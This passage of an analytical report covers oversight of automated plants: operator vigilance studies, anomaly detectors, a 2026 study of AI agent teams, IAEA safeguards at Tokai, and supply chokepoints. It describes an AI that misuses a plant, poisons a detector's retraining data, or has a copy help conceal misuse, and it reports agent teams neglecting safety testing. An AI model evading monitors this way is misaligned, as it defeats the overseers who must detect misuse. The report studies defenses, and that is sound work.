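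Remote operators usually watch more than one thing, and experiments have given mixed results on whether their performance at this declines over time. In one experiment with three displays, performance fell from the first signal onward. Other experiments with six to 36 sources found little or no decline over several hours, though participants missed signals throughout. These results give no clear limit on how many machines or plants one person can supervise.

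### Relying on a system that works

In a plant, software usually monitors first and the operator checks the software. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this arrangement with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed.

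Some participants had an automatic system that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the system's reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. Consistency seems to have mattered more than quality, since the constant group included people whose system was always poor.

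Participants who only had to monitor detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, but these sessions lasted half an hour and his lasted two hours. The result suggests that a remote operator who also handles schedules, orders and phone calls will check the automation less than one who only monitors. An owner who wants to save on staff has a reason to give operators those other tasks.

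*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. People also make mistakes by following a faulty decision aid or by failing to act when it gives no warning. Neither training nor instructions prevented these mistakes, and teams made them as well as individuals, so a second operator using the same software might add little protection.

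Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when people have to take over from failed automation. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made it fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Leaving operators more control reduced the loss of understanding. They attributed this loss mainly to the shift from working on the task to passively following it.

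Other experiments suggest that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack analogy, because a taller tree falls harder. A factory owner benefits from the improvement every day and may never experience the failure, so automating further will usually look like the right choice.

### Operators in real control rooms

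The best evidence from real workplaces comes from nuclear power stations. In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), Mumaw, Roth and colleagues studied how operators keep track of a plant during normal operation. An earlier account of the fieldwork, *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), describes more than 200 hours of observation and interviews with 27 operators at two plants, or about one shift per operator.

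Readings and alarms changed constantly, and the hard part for operators was working out which changes mattered. They found ways to suppress the meaningless ones, make important readings stand out, and produce information that the designers had not planned to give them. In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, Roth compares this to problem-solving rather than to a vigilance task. Operators worked this way at both of the Canadian plants, although one had old hard-wired instruments and the other had somewhat more computer technology.

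Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a more modern, computer-based control room and reported similar strategies in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* An earlier report on the same plant, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, adds that operators adjusted their own workload to keep it manageable and that the computer displays required them to know more about the interface.

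Skilled people with a detailed view of one plant can therefore do much better than the clock test suggests. But the operators in these studies had a stream of readings to work with, while engineers who get only alarms on their phones, as at FANUC, have little information for this kind of investigation. The operators may also have been more active than usual because researchers were watching them.

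According to *Case Study*, a chapter on nuclear control rooms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned in March 1987 that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom power station had been sleeping on duty. The commission found that this happened mainly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and involved supervisors as well as operators. A week later it shut the plant down, the first time it had closed a plant because of its operators. The chapter says the commission "was notified", so somebody had noticed the sleeping and reported it, but a remote centre with one person on the night shift has nobody else there to do that.

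In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. They compared diagrams of the equipment with "ecological" displays, which show how the physical quantities in a process ought to relate to one another. The ecological displays markedly improved operators' monitoring for events nobody had anticipated, but made no difference to other kinds of task.

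At Taum Sauk, a screen that plotted the water pumped in against the rise in level would have made it hard to miss that the reading had stopped rising while the pumps ran. Such a display would be less useful for detecting an unapproved product, because the physical relationships it shows would look normal even if the machine were cutting the wrong part.

Laboratory results are most useful for understanding how well an operator watches for a fault described in advance. Participants in the clock test, for example, knew what a double step looked like. Vigilance tests don't measure how well people notice things that nobody described to them. The experiments also leave out most of what workers on site use, such as smell, sound and conversation. They can show that a remote operator is a weak formal monitor, but not how much better a passing cleaner would have done.

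### False alarms from software

Software doesn't get bored or fall asleep, but it has a similar problem with the criterion for raising an alarm. An anomaly detector learns from images or readings of normal production and scores how unusual each new one is. Engineers choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts a day, and its detector catches 99% of strange parts while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. This sounds accurate, but it means about 100 false alarms a day. If the scores for normal and strange parts follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold has these effects:

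| Normal parts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Strange parts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 a day | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 100 days | 46% |

The numbers are invented, and real scores are rarely so tidy. A new batch of material or a change in the lighting can make normal parts look unusual and cause more false alarms. An operator who gets 100 false alarms a day will probably start dismissing alarms, in which case the 99% detection rate means little.

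Even a 46% chance of catching each part might be enough to expose unapproved production, because a plant would presumably make more than one copy of a part. If the detector judged each copy independently, it would miss ten in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But the copies look alike, so a detector that passes the first will probably pass the others.

A detector of this kind could partly replace the cleaner who found a strange part in a bin. It doesn't need a list of known faults, and unlike a camera that compares each part with the drawing for its job, it can flag a well-made part that the plant has never produced before. However, it needs a stable pattern of normal production to learn from, and a shop as varied as SCOPE would provide very little of one. Engineers also have to retrain it whenever the plant changes products, and an AI system that controlled the retraining could add the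 unapproved part to the normal examples.

### Teams of AI agents

A language model could go further than an anomaly detector by checking what a part was for. A large plant might use several AI agents, each responsible for one area, such as deliveries, machines or maintenance. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines how safety changes when agents divide up a job that one of them could do alone.

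In Srinivasan and colleagues' main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The researchers deliberately made these goals incompatible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to either exceed the budget or leave patients with sepsis untreated. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team made up of a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

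With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only one to five points for the two weaker models. The ranking changed on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, while the gaps for the other models were 12 to 17 points. An owner therefore can't tell from how a model behaves alone, or from one test of a team, how a team will behave on another task.

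Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out what went wrong. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem when they did discover it. Some treated the problem as another agent's responsibility or found a reason to accept it. Each agent had done its own part, but none was assigned the whole program.

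A statistical comparison supports this explanation. Across all the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team on average. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference fell to about four points, so those behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the difference, and did so consistently only for Opus 4.7.

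The remedies that sound most natural mostly failed on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | Partly closed it with two models |
| Agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Not reliable |
| Every programmer is told it is responsible for the whole system's safety | Not reliable |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Not reliable |
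| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Small, inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Closed it with three of five models |
| Safety lead and specification together | Closed it with all five |

Combining a lead with a specification was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead brought teams using Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

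The failure of shared responsibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to recreate a workforce's informal check with many AI agents. Telling eight agents that safety was everyone's job did not work reliably, while giving one of them the job and the power to act usually did. The auditors in Dyck and colleagues' fraud study also found more fraud once new standards gave them more responsibility. In the pump-housing plant, one agent might confirm that there was an order for the solvent and another that every part matched its drawing. If no agent had the job of looking at the whole plant, they might all fail to ask why it needed solvent.

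These agents were writing software and proposals, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about factories. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and a plant's agents might have months to notice something that agents on a short project would have no time to see. The agents also knew the safety goal from the start, whereas a monitoring agent in a plant would have the harder task of recognising a problem that nobody had mentioned.

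The more serious difference is that every agent in the experiments was supposed to cooperate, and none was told to hide anything. A safety lead can make up for colleagues that fail to check. But if the lead is a copy of the AI system that runs the plant, it may have the same blind spots, and if that system is deliberately misusing the plant, the copy might help conceal it. An owner could reduce this risk by using a different model as the lead, giving it instruments that the plant's software can't alter, and having it report to a person outside the plant. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test any of these measures against an agent that was trying to deceive the others.

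## What nuclear inspectors and the law require of unattended plants

Nuclear inspectors have long had to consider that a plant's operator might be deceiving them. The IAEA, the UN watchdog whose cameras recorded the broken centrifuges at Natanz, checks an operator's books against instruments that the operator can't easily falsify. It has done this since the late 1980s at an automated plutonium plant in Tokai, Japan. People work at the plant every day, so it isn't lights-out, but nobody handles the product in normal operation. Few ordinary laws on automated equipment require comparable checks.

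### A plant run from a control room

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai makes fuel for two Japanese reactors from mixed oxide, or MOX, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. A state-backed company called PNC built it. Ohtani and Higuma, writing for PNC, say construction ran from 1982 to 1987 and give radiation as a main reason for full automation. In an older MOX plant, workers' exposure rises with the amount of plutonium they handle. *Material Accountancy System at a New Automated Mixed-Oxide Facility* reports that operators at Tokai need no direct access to nuclear material during normal operation. Carts and cranes move it while staff watch from a control room.

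At full capacity, the plant would process about a ton of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so a year's plutonium would be enough for about 125 bombs.

Automation also kept the inspectors away from the plutonium. They normally had a sample taken from the production line to a measuring station. Menlove, Abhold and colleagues explain in *Smart unattended systems for plutonium safeguards* (1996) that this could not be done in an automated plant, because the robots use special containers that are hard to remove from the line. The inspectors' instruments therefore had to be built into the line.

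### How the checks fit together

The system starts with accounts of nuclear material. If a plant begins a month with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 80 and ships 70, it should have 210 left. If a physical count finds only 207, the missing three kilograms are "material unaccounted for". In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) list the possible causes: powder stuck in the equipment, scrap that is hard to measure, bad estimates, incompetence, theft, or diversion by the state itself.

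The operator writes the accounts, so the IAEA needs its own evidence for them. Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, describe how it gets this evidence as the material moves through the plant:

1. The operator declares each canister of plutonium powder that arrives.
2. On its way into the store, the canister passes through a neutron counter built into the transfer system. The count shows how much plutonium is inside, while a camera reads the canister's number and a sensor records which way it is moving.
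3. Cameras watch the store. At the monthly inspection, the inspectors review the images and don't measure the stored canisters again.
4. As machines turn the powder into pellets, rods and finished fuel assemblies, other detectors measure the containers that travel between work stations, the powder stuck inside the equipment, and the drums of waste.
5. Another detector measures the finished assemblies in their store.
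6. Inspectors compare all these records with the operator's accounts and visit to check some of the material themselves.

Each instrument covers a gap left by another. A camera can show that a canister stayed in place but not that it still contains plutonium, and a neutron counter cannot measure a canister that bypasses it. The IAEA also uses seals, which reveal whether somebody has opened a container. According to Kuperman and colleagues, some reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, have seals on their tanks of dissolved plutonium. But much of a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals or cameras to cover.

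The detectors run with no inspector present, so the IAEA has to know that nobody has altered their data. *Smart unattended systems for plutonium safeguards* reports that the designers built in ways to authenticate the readings. The operators at Natanz had no such protection. From 2005, the canister counter could also send its data straight to the inspectors' office.

### Fewer visits, at less predictable times

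For many years, the inspectors made eleven scheduled two-day visits to the plant a year, each requiring 14 person-days of work, and one longer scheduled check of everything. PNC's successor stopped production for 25 days a year for the inspections, and its staff spent more than twice as much time on them as the inspectors did.

In 2007, Japan and the IAEA agreed on the outline of a different arrangement. The operator would submit its accounts more often, perhaps weekly, detectors throughout the plant would transmit their readings, and two inspectors would visit on random days. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, describes the schedule for these visits. The inspectors would announce themselves at 8.30 a.m., receive a list of the plant's material within 20 minutes, choose what to check, and begin at 9 a.m., just as the machines started to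 move material. Fewer than ten such visits would take place each year, requiring at most 20 person-days instead of 154.

The annual check, which takes about 30 person-days, would stay, and inspectors' total time in the building would fall from about 184 person-days a year to about 50. The remaining visits may reveal more, though, because inspectors arriving on a random day would see the plant running, with plutonium in storage, in the machines and on the move. On scheduled days, they always saw it stopped, with its material put away for them.

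The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt diversion of plutonium within a month, and random visits alone couldn't meet that deadline. If ten visits a year fell on independent random dates, the chance that none came in a particular month would be about 42% ((11/12)¹⁰). The weekly accounts and the remote readings would have to cover any months without a visit.

The scheduled visits weren't a strong check on their own either. Asano and colleagues give β as 0.8 for the monthly measurements and 0.1 for the annual one. β usually stands for the chance of missing a diversion, so a single monthly check would catch one only about 20% of the time. If the plutonium stayed missing and the checks were independent, eleven of them would have a 91% chance of catching it, but most likely long after the one-month deadline.

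### How small a loss the accounts can show

Like the programs that look for pipeline leaks, plutonium accounts can't show a loss smaller than the measurement error. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss its accounts could be expected to detect:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative error in the measurements and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two stocktakings. The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard deviations, one to give a 95% chance of detecting a real loss and the other to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%. For the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, with an error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, E is 246 kg, or about 30 bombs' worth.

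Frequent accounting helps because less material passes through the plant between counts. At the Tokai plant's full rate of a ton a year, the same 1% error would give an E of 33 kg over a year but 2.7 kg over a month. This calculation includes only the error in measuring what goes in and out, not the error in measuring what is still inside the machines.

Frequent accounting also produces more false alarms, the same trade-off as with anomaly detectors on a production line. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if run monthly, and a 93% chance if run weekly. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

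### Plutonium stuck in the glove boxes

The formula leaves out an error that caused a long dispute at Tokai. The plant processes powder in glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with glass panels and built-in gloves. Plutonium dust stuck to the equipment inside them. Engineers and inspectors noticed the build-up soon after production began in October 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. Japan and the United States developed a detector to measure the dust through the box walls. An inspection in 1990 found about 20 kg, and by 1994 the figure was about 70 kg.

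The designers had expected roughly 1.5 kg of plutonium in each of the 17 boxes, or about 25 kg in all. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report in an anti-nuclear newsletter, says that three boxes alone held 43 kg. A PNC spokesman said the company had never expected so much to stick.

PNC argued that nothing was missing, because the detector showed that the plutonium was in the boxes. But officials put the detector's error at 10%, some engineers put it at 15%, and a later critical account mentions cases of 30%. An error of 15% on 69 kg is about 10 kg, more than enough for a bomb. Lyman writes that the IAEA therefore couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that somebody had taken eight kilograms. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the boxes, remove the powder and analyse it directly, but PNC resisted.

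The dispute stayed private until 9 May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, published a letter asking the US government to press for the plant's closure. Japanese officials replied that they had told the IAEA everything, though one admitted they hadn't thought it appropriate to announce the matter. Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, thought diversion was unlikely.

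PNC then agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and replace the old boxes with ones that would trap less. The work cost about $100 million. In November 1996, PNC announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. Leventhal and Dolley (1999), in *The Plutonium Fallacy*, put the remainder at about 10 kg and note that this was still more than a bomb's worth. They ran the group that had exposed the dispute, so they had a reason to stress what was left. But their figure hardly differs from PNC's, and neither is evidence of theft.

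The formal system noticed the problem early but was slow to resolve it. Inspectors knew within months of the start that the books and the measurements might not match, but it took six years and outside publicity before anybody opened the boxes. AmerenUE's staff at Taum Sauk also knew that their gauges were wrong and put off the repair. At Tokai, however, the IAEA had a number it could use to challenge the operator, PNC, which couldn't easily explain it away once the dispute became public.

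Nuclear material accounts can sometimes reveal accidents that instruments miss. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, into a shielded part of the building where nobody worked. Several safety indicators were faulty. Lyman writes that the first warning came in March 2005, when the department that kept the nuclear accounts found that the amounts shipped and received didn't agree. By then the pipe had been leaking for about eight months, although the plant's owner had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. If workers had been able to walk past, they would have seen the pool much sooner.

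Some large discrepancies exist only on paper. In 2003, Japan admitted that a reprocessing plant, also at Tokai, had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. Japan later attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the amounts attributed to the three causes so precisely.

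### What made the system possible

The IAEA can enter the Tokai plant because countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. Japan also built institutions for these inspections, including a technical centre in 1972, and the IAEA has had an office in Tokyo since 1984, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. No treaty gives inspectors a routine right to enter a factory that makes phones or robots to check whether it is making something else. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand an inspection of any site in another, but only to look for breaches of the ban on chemical weapons.

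The inspectors also had to track only one kind of material. Plutonium gives off neutrons that a detector can count through the wall of a container, and eight kilograms of it matter wherever they are. An ordinary factory has no comparable material to track. At the hypothetical pump-housing plant, the steel accounts could balance to the gram while the machines cut weapon parts, because those parts would still leave as finished goods. Nuclear accounting can show that material is missing, but the harder problem in a general-purpose plant is detecting when material has been made into the wrong product.

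PNC also began working with the instruments' designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1986, two years before production started, according to *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility*. This early start made it possible to build a neutron counter into the canister system. Owners don't always allow such close involvement. In 2004, before reaching an agreement with the inspectors, Brazil put large parts of an enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its trade secrets.

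Planning started even earlier for J-MOX, a fully automated fuel plant beside the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Chew, Emmer and colleagues report in *J-MOX Project* that the IAEA set up a project team in 2005, five years before construction began. Inspectors visit during construction to confirm that the builders are following the declared design, and they have used three-dimensional models to decide where to put instruments in rooms that haven't been built. An inspector who knows where every pipe and conveyor should go is much more likely to recognise one that shouldn't be there. Inspectors would have no fixed design to compare with in a factory that reprograms general-purpose robots every week.

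J-MOX will need more than 20 unattended detector systems and more than 50 cameras. The owner, the Japanese government and the IAEA share the work and the cost, so they also share some of the instruments. One system for measuring plutonium stuck in the glove boxes belongs to the owner, so the IAEA must find a way to split the signal securely and authenticate its own copy. Delays have raised the cost further, since equipment ages in storage and software goes out of date before the plant opens.

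All of this relied on Japan's willingness to help. Designers of the Rokkasho inspection system told colleagues that the most important factor was "the open and full cooperation between all parties". Lyman takes this as a warning, because inspections matter most where the operator is hostile. An AI system misusing a plant would be a hostile operator. Authenticated instruments and surprise visits would still offer some protection, but the system would also be preparing the accounts and might have helped design the production line.

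The public gets much less detail than the inspectors. Japan has published its holdings of separated plutonium every year since 1994 (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026). CNIC's *Data*, from the nuclear information centre that Takagi helped to run, criticises the 2004 figures for combining several kinds of loss in one entry, including nine kilograms at the fuel plant. A breakdown became available only after a member of parliament asked questions.

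### Laws that require somebody to watch

Outside the nuclear inspection system, safety laws come closest to requiring a human presence. The table shows how far four of them go. Its last column is a judgement based on what each law requires people to check.

| Law | Main duty | Can the person be elsewhere? | Would it reveal a change in what a plant makes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervision of autonomous mobile machines; logs of safety software | Yes | Rarely |
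| EU AI Act | People able to understand, override and stop high-risk AI | Yes | Only if the change also created a risk the Act covers |
| US pipeline control-room rules | Limits on fatigue and workload; checks on alarms | Yes | Only through unusual flows or pressures |
| US reactor staffing rules | Licensed operators on site and at the controls | Traditionally no | Sometimes, because trained people see how the reactor is run |

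The EU Machinery Regulation applies to machines that makers put on the market from 20 January 2027. An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless cart, must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information about it, stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run when this function is off. The supervisor needs to know where the machine is and whether it is about to hit something, but has no duty to ask what it is carrying. A robot arm bolted to the floor isn't mobile, so the supervision rule doesn't cover it.

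The same regulation requires machines to log interventions in their safety software and the versions loaded after sale, and to keep these records for five years. Authorities can ask for the log, but only to check that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. The log could help investigators after an attack like the one at Natanz if the attackers had changed the safety software. A new cutting program that made a different part would normally not change that software, so it might not appear in the log.

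The EU AI Act imposes a broader duty. Makers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Organisations that use it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for most of the uses it lists, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, no factory has to comply yet.

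The duty would not apply to much of the AI in a factory anyway. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain products or in essential services such as water and electricity, or when it allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or evaluates their performance. Software that decides what a plant should make next would usually not be high-risk. If a firm replaced all its workers with robots, the AI that had managed them would no longer be high-risk on that ground.

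The US pipeline rules address many of the weaknesses that psychologists have found in remote operators. Since 2009, the regulator, PHMSA, has required companies with control rooms to limit controllers' hours, give them enough time off for eight hours' sleep, and review once a year whether they have time to react to alarms. Each month, companies must also look for safety-related readings that somebody has switched off, silenced or overridden by hand. Such a check at Taum Sauk might have drawn attention to the probes that staff had reprogrammed and raised. But the rules apply to the people in a control room, and include little about what anyone should notice beyond the pipeline's condition. A separate rule has long required operators of oil and other liquid pipelines to inspect the ground along the route at least 26 times a year, which brings somebody near the equipment, although the inspection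 can be done from an aircraft.

Nuclear reactors have the strictest rule on presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing regulations require a site with one working reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls. Their job is to prevent accidents, but they also know what normal operation looks like and would probably question an unusual request to move fuel. The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom met the rule on numbers, so the rule does not ensure that operators pay attention.

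That rule is becoming more flexible. The commission has already accepted a NuScale design in which one control room runs up to twelve small reactors. Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that the commission completed in 2026, lets a company propose its own staffing based on an analysis of what people must do to keep the reactor safe. If a reactor can shut down and cool itself without help, the analysis may justify very few people. This is reasonable as a safety argument, because the old staffing numbers were based on reactors that needed quick human action. But an analysis of safety tasks leaves out what an operator might notice while doing something else, so a company that followed it exactly could lose those chance observations without having to consider them.

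## Where production could be checked or stopped

Rules on staffing and inspection apply inside a plant. Governments could also check or stop robot production from outside, by controlling something the plant has to buy. For that they would need a chokepoint, a stage of production that few can supply and many need. A good one passes four tests:

1. Few suppliers can make the item.
2. Buyers have no quick substitute for it.
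3. Someone outside the plant can see the orders or shipments.
4. Someone has the power to act on what they see, and the will to do it.

An input with many suppliers but visible orders can still reveal a build-up, even if nobody could use it to stop one.

### What a robot factory has to buy

Precision reducers seem the obvious place to check or stop humanoid production, because current output of the planetary and cycloidal types limits it to about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put output of the compact strain-wave type, used in wrists and fingers, at about 12 million a year, enough for a million humanoids. Yet the consulting firm McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates strain-wave drives as more exposed to shortages than cycloidal ones. Only a few firms make strain-wave drives, including Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and the Chinese newcomer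 Leaderdrive, and adding capacity takes special tooling and long testing. The two assessments are compatible because Denain and Rivière estimate current output, while McKinsey considers how fast it could grow.

Reducers do worse on the other tests. Designers can swap one type of reducer for another in some joints. Chinese firms that accept low profit margins are entering the market, and Denain and Rivière think total output could reasonably double by 2028. Reducer makers know who their customers are, but have no particular reason to tell a government.

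Rare-earth magnets are a stronger candidate because most buyers depend on a single government's permission to get them. The powerful, light motors in a robot's joints need magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. McKinsey estimates that China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing and refining. The supply is large. According to Tom's Hardware's *China issues first batch of general rare earth export licenses*, year-to-date figures released in October 2025 showed that China had exported 45,290 tons of magnets. That would be enough for about 11 million humanoid robots if each needed four kilograms.

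The supply of AI chips for data centres would be the easiest to check or stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacture them, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. Industry estimates have long put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A robot's onboard computer is a more ordinary product. McKinsey reports that most humanoid makers buy standard modules, and that fitting these into a safe system is harder than obtaining them. Controlling data-centre chips would therefore limit the AI that directs a factory more than the number of robots the factory could build.

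Factories cut gears, housings and moulds on machine tools. China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools by value, but the most precise ones still come mainly from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. A few firms, led by FANUC, Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, supply most of the high-end controllers. But machine tools last for decades and can make parts for more machine tools, so a country that already has enough good ones could expand production without placing an order that a foreign government would see.

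Every plant also needs a building and electricity. Denain and Rivière say a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, even in China, so anyone watching satellite images would have some warning. Satellite monitoring works best for large projects, but a plant making 10,000 humanoids a year would need only about 10,000 square metres at the density they assume, the size of an ordinary warehouse. UBTech's plant in Liuzhou has that capacity and is slightly larger.

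China generates about a third of the world's electricity, so it could power new factories more easily than most countries. A power company can refuse a new connection, but a firm can then install its own turbines or solar panels. Neither the power company nor the local planning office usually has a reason to ask whether a factory will keep making what it was built to make.

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence.

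| Input | Few suppliers | No quick substitute | Visible orders | Someone able and willing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | Yes, but the number is growing | Partly | Mostly to the makers | Nobody so far |
| Rare-earth magnets | Yes, nearly all in China | Mostly | Yes, for exports | China, for its own reasons |
| AI chips for data centres | Yes | Yes | Mostly | The United States; China for its own makers |
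| High-precision machine tools | Fairly few | Partly, since old tools last | At sale, and sometimes when moved | Exporting countries, unevenly |
| Electricity and buildings | One grid, many builders | Partly | Yes, for large sites | Local authorities, rarely about a plant's purpose |

### China's magnet licences

In April 2025, China began to require a separate licence for each export of seven rare earths and related magnets. *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth licences* describes this as retaliation against US tariffs. Shipments slumped, and manufacturers of everything from electric cars to weapons feared they would have to stop production. The disruption was fairly short, and by the October figures, magnet exports for the year were only 5.2% below the previous year's.

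Tesla was among the companies affected. McKinsey notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said publicly that magnet supply held back production of the Optimus humanoid. Musk told investors in April 2025 that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. It is unclear how many more robots Tesla would have built without the shortage, because Optimus was still in development and had other problems. The episode shows that a licensing office can slow a humanoid project within weeks and may ask what the parts are for. But the office has to judge the answer from documents, and the network behind SCOPE had prepared a false answer for everyone who asked.

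The April list of materials that need export licences never included neodymium, the main rare earth in these magnets, as the analyst Henry Sanderson told S&P Global (2026). It does include dysprosium and terbium, which makers add so that magnets keep their strength when hot. A designer who could keep a motor cool might do without them by accepting less power or more weight. The licences apply only to exports, so they did not slow the Chinese firms that make most of the world's humanoids.

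In October 2025, China announced much broader controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that they added five more rare earths and for the first time covered goods made abroad with Chinese material. China suspended them for a year after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force, but China now also issues one-year general licences that let an exporter supply a named customer without applying for every shipment.

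Access still varies from country to country. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry said it was ready to keep approving rare-earth export licences for Europe, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). In August, the same state newspaper reported that Japan's imports of raw dysprosium fell by 82% in the first half of the year. Fulco writes in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that a September meeting between the American and Chinese leaders made no headway on the restrictions.

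China can therefore stop a foreign robot maker, and has shown that it will. But it did so to gain an advantage in trade talks, and could as easily lift the controls in exchange for lower tariffs. A safety policy that relied on these licences would depend on negotiations that are not about safety.

Licensing also gives governments information, because applicants have to say who will use the goods. Shaping Tomorrow's *Suspended, Not Dismantled* (2026) argues that the applications give Beijing a map of Western supply chains, though it presents this as an early sign and not an established fact. A government that wanted early warning of a robot build-up would find such a map useful even if it approved every application.

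### Machine tools that lock when moved

Governments have controlled exports of machine tools for much longer, partly because a tool that cuts good gears can also cut good centrifuge parts. More than 40 countries coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and civilian goods with military uses. Whether a machine tool is listed depends mainly on its accuracy and how many axes it can move on at once.

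An export licence covers the first buyer, but a machine tool may have several owners. Some Japanese makers, including DMG Mori and Mazak, therefore fit relocation locks. If a sensor detects that somebody has moved the machine, the controller keeps it from running until the maker unlocks it. The maker can check where the machine is and who has it before unlocking it. Few other controls on factory equipment still work years after the sale.

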